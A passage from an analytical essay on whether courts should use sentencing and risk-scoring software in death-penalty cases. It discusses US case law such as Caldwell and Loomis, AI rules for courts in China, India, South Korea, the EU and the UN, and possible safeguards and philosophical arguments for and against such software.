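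The state's best argument against disclosure comes from non-capital cases. Two federal appeals courts have let judges keep a probation officer's recommended sentence secret, as long as the defendant sees the facts behind it, treating the recommendation as an opinion. A state could argue that a program's recommendation of death is an opinion too. Villasenor and Foggo reject this and argue that withholding the data, the method or the result violates the defendant's rights. Their argument is stronger, at least where the sentence may be death, because a lawyer can guess fairly well how a probation officer got from a robbery conviction to a recommendation of prison, but not how a program with hundreds of weighted inputs reached its recommendation.

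Access also doesn't prove that a score is wrong. If a program rates 100 people as high-risk and only five reoffend, the label was clearly misleading for the group. A defendant can't show this from a single score, yet bears the burden of proving an error. If the program changes every few weeks, there may be no track record to examine.

State rules of evidence apply at sentencing in Texas but not in Wisconsin, Illinois or Indiana. A Texas defence lawyer could therefore ask the judge to exclude an unreliable score before the jury hears it, though Texas courts allowed jurors to hear James Grigson's "one hundred percent" prediction.

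### Who feels responsible

In *Caldwell v. Mississippi* (1985), the Supreme Court vacated a death sentence after a prosecutor told jurors that their decision was not final because the state's highest court would review it. The Court held that a state may not execute someone if the sentencer was led to believe that responsibility for the decision lay elsewhere.

An official-looking score could create the same belief. If a prosecutor told jurors that the state's validated system had "determined" that the defendant belonged in the death category, the defence would have a strong argument under *Caldwell*. Telling them "The program recommends death, but the decision is yours" would probably be lawful, because the Court later limited the rule to statements that misdescribe the sentencer's role. The rule covers only what people tell the sentencer, so a judge who knows that the program only advises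 can feel relieved that it recommends the same sentence without breaking the rule.

*Caldwell* also affects how courts can describe their safeguards. Telling jurors that an appeal court will check their decision with a better program would come close to what the Mississippi prosecutor did.

### *State v. Loomis* and its warnings

The best-known American ruling on sentencing software comes from Wisconsin, which has no death penalty. Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges connected to a drive-by shooting and received six years in prison. The judge's file included high risk scores from COMPAS, a program whose maker treated its method as a trade secret. Loomis argued that he could not challenge a score without knowing how the program calculated it.

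The Wisconsin Supreme Court ruled against Loomis in July 2016. It distinguished his case from Gardner's because Loomis had seen the same scores as the judge and could check the answers used to calculate them. The sentencing judge had also given other reasons for the sentence. This reasoning addresses mistakes in the inputs but not mistakes in the formula, such as the postcode defect.

The court barred judges from using the score to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. If a state with the death penalty adopted that limit, a score could not lawfully justify a death sentence. Texas would have to change its statute to adopt it, because the statute requires the jury to decide whether the defendant is dangerous.

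Judges must also receive written warnings with the score. These include warnings that the company keeps the weights secret, that scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have raised concerns about racial disparities. But the warnings give no guidance on how much to adjust the score, so a judge who learns that the program may overstate the risk for black defendants still doesn't know whether to read an 8 as a 7 or a 4.

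In *Machine Advice with a Warning about Machine Limitations* (2021), Engel and Grgić-Hlača tested the warnings on 878 Americans with jury experience, using 50 past cases whose outcomes were known. The warnings changed people's estimates of risk and their confidence, but not their bail decisions. Plainer wording made little difference. Strong graphic warnings, combined with feedback and payment for accuracy, made people follow the advice less, but particularly when the advice was good. The participants were not judges and no life was at stake, but the result gives little reason to think that a paragraph of warnings would protect a capital defendant.

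### Rules in other countries

China's rules make the judge responsible. In December 2022, the Supreme People's Court issued opinions that limit AI to an assisting role. The court's president, Zhang Jun, said in March 2026 that only judges can bear judicial responsibility, according to Caixin's *Two Sessions* (2026).

Whether this makes judges more independent depends on how the penalty for a mistake compares with the penalty for departing from the system's prediction. The earlier model of deviation alerts set the judge's penalty at 10 for a mistake and 2 for having to explain a departure. The cut-off for imposing death was then 40% when the system predicted a death sentence. If Zhang's principle doubled the penalty for a mistake to 20, the cut-off would rise to 45%, closer to the 50% of a judge with no alerts. But a judge who expects nobody to discover the mistake has little reason to change.

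India may soon have stricter rules. Mondaq's *Human Primacy In The Age Of Algorithms* reports that a committee of India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for all the country's courts in June 2026. The Hindi newspaper Dainik Jagran (2026) still described them as a draft in late November. The regulations would ban, without exception, software that scores the risk of reoffending or absconding. Courts could not use unexplainable systems in matters of personal liberty. Courts would also have to tell the parties about AI use that could affect the proceedings, according to Financial Express' *Supreme Court’s AI framework explained*.

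The Indian draft is less clear about a program that proposes a sentence. The Pioneer's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes a rule against reaching any judicial outcome by algorithm "alone". A judge who reads a recommendation and then signs the judgment could claim to have followed that rule. Hindustan Times' *What Supreme Court’s proposed regulations for AI use in courts mean* says AI outputs would be advisory and the judge would have to scrutinize them independently. But Business Standard's *SC releases draft rules for use of AI in courts* reports that AI could not influence judicial deliberations, which would seem to rule out sentencing advice. According to Mondaq, officials could also skip checking an AI output if they recorded their reasons. That exception makes sense for a hearing schedule but would be dangerous for a summary of mitigating evidence. The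 final wording matters because India's courts still impose death sentences.

South Korea is moving towards more software under a plan its Supreme Court adopted in December 2025, which includes improving the sentencing system and assessing the risk of reoffending (Choi and Oh, 2026). *Governing adjudication with AI* reviews Korean research on predicting judgments and finds that lawyers and engineers had worked almost entirely apart. No study had authors from both fields, and no legal study had evaluated a Korean model. The paper recommends that courts start with simple models whose workings a lawyer can follow, and predict guilt, the applicable law and the sentence as separate steps. South Korea still has the death penalty in law but has executed nobody since 1997.

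In the European Union, the AI Act classes software that helps judges interpret facts or apply the law as high-risk. Developers must design such systems so that the person overseeing them can stay aware of automation bias and can reject the output. Amnesty International's *Artificial Intelligence and Judicial Systems* criticises the Act for mentioning this bias only in passing. The test of the Wisconsin warnings suggests that being aware of a bias does little to prevent it. The developers' duties were due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them until as late as December 2027. The delay would have little direct effect on executions, because no EU country has the death penalty and the Act probably doesn't cover a European company that sells sentencing software only to courts outside the EU.

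In July 2025, the UN's special rapporteur on the independence of judges published the broadest recommendations, in *Artificial intelligence in judicial systems* (Satterthwaite, 2025). Satterthwaite argues that everyone has a right to a human judge, that judges should decide which tools their courts adopt, and that predictive software should never be a basis for detention. A rule against using risk scores to justify detention should also rule out using them to justify execution, but Satterthwaite does not mention the death penalty. None of the Chinese, Indian, Korean or European rules appears to single out capital cases either, so a Chinese judge choosing between execution and a suspended death sentence seems to work under the same AI rules as a judge sentencing someone for theft.

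### Which procedures have evidence behind them

Nobody appears to have tested any safeguard in a court deciding whether to impose a death sentence. The table shows the closest evidence for each main procedure.

| Procedure | Closest evidence | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Judge decides before seeing the advice | Spanish experiment on guilt | Small gain, possibly chance |
| One-way advice | Virginia's sentencing courts | More lenient with a recommendation, harsher without |
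| Defence can challenge the evidence | Mock trials on dangerousness | Jurors still preferred the weaker evidence |
| Written reasons | Alabama's override cases | Overrides towards death continued |
| No penalty for departing | None | Proposal only |
| Logging and outside audit | None on sentences | Proposal only |
| No software in capital cases | None | Proposal only |

One possible safeguard is to have judges decide before they see the software's advice. In the Spanish experiment, 43% of the people who judged a case before seeing wrong advice ended with the right answer, compared with 37% of those who saw the advice first. With about 75 people in each group, that gap could easily be due to chance. Some people who judged first gave up a right answer after seeing the advice, so deciding first helps mainly if the judge cannot change the decision afterward.

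A court could ask the judge to write down and seal a provisional sentence, and show the judge the program's output only if that sentence was death. The program's advice could then not lead a judge to impose death on a defendant the judge already meant to spare. The sealed sentences would also give researchers a record of what judges favoured before seeing any advice, which nearly all existing data lack.

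**One-way advice.** Under that procedure, a program that found no reason for mercy could still make the judge less inclined to grant it, as the empty box seems to have done in Virginia. To reduce this risk, the court could send the output to the defence lawyer instead of the judge. The lawyer would present anything useful. If the lawyer presented nothing, the judge would not know whether the program had found nothing or the lawyer had never run it. If every defence lawyer ran the program routinely, the judge could again infer something from a lawyer's silence, though probably no more than from silence about any other kind of mitigating evidence. Florida's experience with its one-way rule suggests that the state must also not relax other protections in exchange.

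**Defence access** is most likely to catch plain factual errors, such as another man's robbery conviction in the defendant's record. The defendant is often the only person who can see at once that the entry is wrong. Finding errors in the formula requires an expert, and Thomas Barefoot's lawyer had none. Trade secrets are a weaker obstacle than companies suggest, because a court can issue a protective order, as Villasenor and Foggo recommend, that lets the defence examine the software without making it public.

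Deviation alerts make Chinese judges explain why they depart from the software's answer, but not why they follow it. According to Satterthwaite, UNESCO fears that judges would then write judgments to justify rejecting a program's answer instead of explaining their decision. Requiring judges to give reasons in both cases should correct this. In the model of deviation alerts, if explaining puts a burden of 2 on the judge whatever they decide, the cut-off returns to 50%. If judges must explain only death sentences, the cut-off is 60%, whichever sentence the system predicts.

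Following the program may be much easier to explain, though, because the judge can copy its reasons. If the burden of explaining agreement is 0.5 and the burden of explaining a departure is 2, the cut-off when the system predicts death is 42.5%, barely higher than the 40% with no duty to explain agreement. A better rule would require the judge to identify the strongest mitigating evidence in the file and explain, without using the program's text, why it was not enough. Appeal courts would also have to enforce the rule, because a duty to give written reasons did not stop Alabama's judges from overriding jury recommendations of life sentences.

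**Protection from penalties.** Satterthwaite cites a warning by the UN Secretary-General that judges may face reprisals for departing from a program's recommendations. A court can keep departures out of performance reviews and promotions, but it can't stop voters from punishing an elected judge. The bail studies suggest that voters do influence judges, so this protection would probably do more in China than in Alabama, where judges are elected.

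**Logging and audit.** American prisoners often wait decades for execution, and hardly any software lasts that long. Villasenor and Foggo propose that courts keep a snapshot of the program and its input data every time it assesses a defendant. A lawyer could then run the same version decades later and look for defects unknown at the trial. Without the snapshot, a proven flaw in the program may not help a prisoner, because nobody can show that it affected that prisoner's score.

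The Indian draft includes annual audits, but the courts would audit themselves. An outside auditor would be more willing to report that a court had bought a bad program. The auditor would not have to wait for hundreds of death sentences, because it could run closed files through the program thousands of times with one detail changed, as researchers did with Chinese judgments. To test the judges as well as the program, the auditor would need the sealed provisional sentences, with judges' names removed so that supervisors could not find out who departs from the program's advice most often.

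If everyone obeyed it, a ban on sentencing software in capital cases would remove the software's direct effect on the choice of sentence. That is a stronger guarantee than any other procedure offers, but a ban is hard to enforce. In a UNESCO survey that Satterthwaite cites, up to 44% of people working in courts had used AI for their work, while only 9% said their organisation had issued guidelines. A ban on official sentencing software would not stop a judge from asking a chatbot at home. It would also have to cover prosecutors, who can bring a program's recommendation into court unnoticed through their sentencing requests.

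A complete ban would also exclude useful software, such as a program that finds a forgotten psychiatric report. A narrower rule would keep most of this benefit by banning recommendations of death and risk scores offered in support of a death sentence, while letting the defence use software to look for mitigating evidence.

The usual alternative is to have the judge check the output. Satterthwaite calls this "the myth of verification". With some systems, no one can see how the program reached its answer, and a judge who repeats all the program's work saves no time. A capital court may be one of the few places where repeating the work is worth the effort, but then the court has less reason to buy the program.

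Satterthwaite describes a randomised trial in Pakistan that compares judges who have an AI tool called JudgeGPT with judges who do not. Pakistan has the death penalty, but nothing in the description suggests that the trial measures death sentences. A similar trial could provide better evidence on safeguards by assigning them at random. For example, half the judges could write a provisional sentence before seeing the software's advice. The trial could use closed capital files so that no defendant is at risk.

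### Should courts use such software at all?

The strongest argument for computerised sentencing is that judges treat similar people differently. Bagaric and Wolf (2018), in *Sentencing by Computer*, cite federal figures from Dallas, where the median sentence was 60 months under one judge and 121.5 months under another. They also cite a study in which black offenders received prison terms 12% longer than white offenders with the same crimes and criminal histories. They would let a program set the sentence, using a published formula with a fixed weight for each factor. Anyone could then see why a defendant received ten years, which most judges' explanations don't make clear.

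A formula treats cases alike only in the facts it counts. Bagaric and Wolf would reduce a sentence for social and economic deprivation only if the crime was neither violent nor sexual, so a murderer's deprived childhood would not count under that heading. In an American capital case, a court bound by that formula would violate *Lockett*. This objection doesn't quite apply to their own proposal, which sets a presumptive sentence of 20 years for first-degree murder and does not provide for execution. But a legislature that wanted to keep the death penalty could adopt the rigid list of factors without the milder sentences.

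Thomsen (2020), in *Iudicium ex Machinae*, argues that letting software decide sentences is permissible in principle, because a well-designed program would come closer to the just sentence than human judges do. In Thomsen's view, designers should build the program from theories of what makes a sentence just rather than train it on past cases, since courts have often punished too harshly. A human would still tell the program whether mitigating circumstances were present.

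People disagree about those theories, so Thomsen suggests weighting each one by how likely it is to be true. For example, if three theories have probabilities of 45%, 30% and 25% and imply prison sentences of 30, 180 and 135 days, the weighted average is about 101 days. The program should also account for how bad a mistake would be under each theory.

Thomsen does not apply the method to executions, but if a designer did, the program could recommend against death even when the designer thought death was probably the better sentence. No sentence lies halfway between death and life imprisonment, so the result depends largely on how bad each mistake would be. Suppose a designer is 55% confident in a theory on which death is slightly better than life imprisonment in a certain case, a gain of 1, and 45% confident in a theory on which any execution is a grave wrong, a loss of 100. The expected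 value of execution is 0.55 − 45, or about −44. The program would recommend death only if the designer were more than 99% confident in the first theory. A designer who considers it a grave wrong to spare a murderer would enter different numbers and could get the opposite answer.

Thomsen nevertheless doubts that countries should try this, because politicians who win votes by promising harsh punishment would influence the program's design, and judges could no longer soften the results. This objection is weaker for advisory software, since the judge can still reject a harsh recommendation. But that helps only where judges are more merciful than politicians and voters, and when Alabama's judges overrode juries, they mostly did so to impose death sentences.

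Taylor (2023) argues in *Justice by Algorithm* that a sentence must be more than accurate, because part of its purpose is to condemn the crime on behalf of the community and to show victims that their rights matter. Taylor imagines a Judge Joe, who always adopts the recommendation of a program as good as any human judge. Joe's sentences are as fair as anyone's, but they express no judgment of his own, so if he gives one robber twice the sentence of another, he isn't telling anyone that the first robbery was worse. Taylor therefore proposes a principle of "meaningful public control", under which people who can speak for the community must be responsible for every sentence. The principle applies even when the software only advises, because a judge may defer to it in practice.

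Those people need not be judges. Taylor accepts that a program's designers could have the necessary control if they worked for a public agency, or for a company under strict public instructions, and understood why the program gave its answers. This makes the principle more practical but exposes its main weakness in capital cases. A legislature that makes death mandatory for murder has complete public control over the sentence, yet *Woodson* forbids such laws. Like the legislators, the program's designers have never met the defendant. Taylor can reply that public control is necessary for a just sentence but may not be sufficient. A death sentence should also require a decision by someone who has heard the evidence about the particular defendant.

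Opponents of the death penalty can object to writing safeguards at all. Tidball-Binz argues that the suffering the death penalty causes, from arrest to execution, is part of its design, and calls on states to halt executions. If that is right, no sentencing procedure can make an execution acceptable, and a well-documented procedure may make executions easier for people to accept. Carol and Jordan Steiker argued similarly in *Sober Second Thoughts* (1995) that decades of elaborate Supreme Court regulation had made death sentences look carefully controlled without making them much fairer. Software could add to that impression with audit reports and consistency scores, especially since people in experiments seem to find even a brief human check reassuring.

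The best reply is that prisoners facing execution can't wait for abolition. A program that finds overlooked evidence of intellectual disability might save someone next year, and refusing to use it for fear of making the system look respectable would sacrifice that person for the campaign. Measuring a system can also help discredit it. New Jersey spent years trying to measure whether its death sentences were consistent, and concern about disproportionate sentences became part of the case for abolition there. Records of a program's advice could provide similar evidence elsewhere if courts let outsiders see them.
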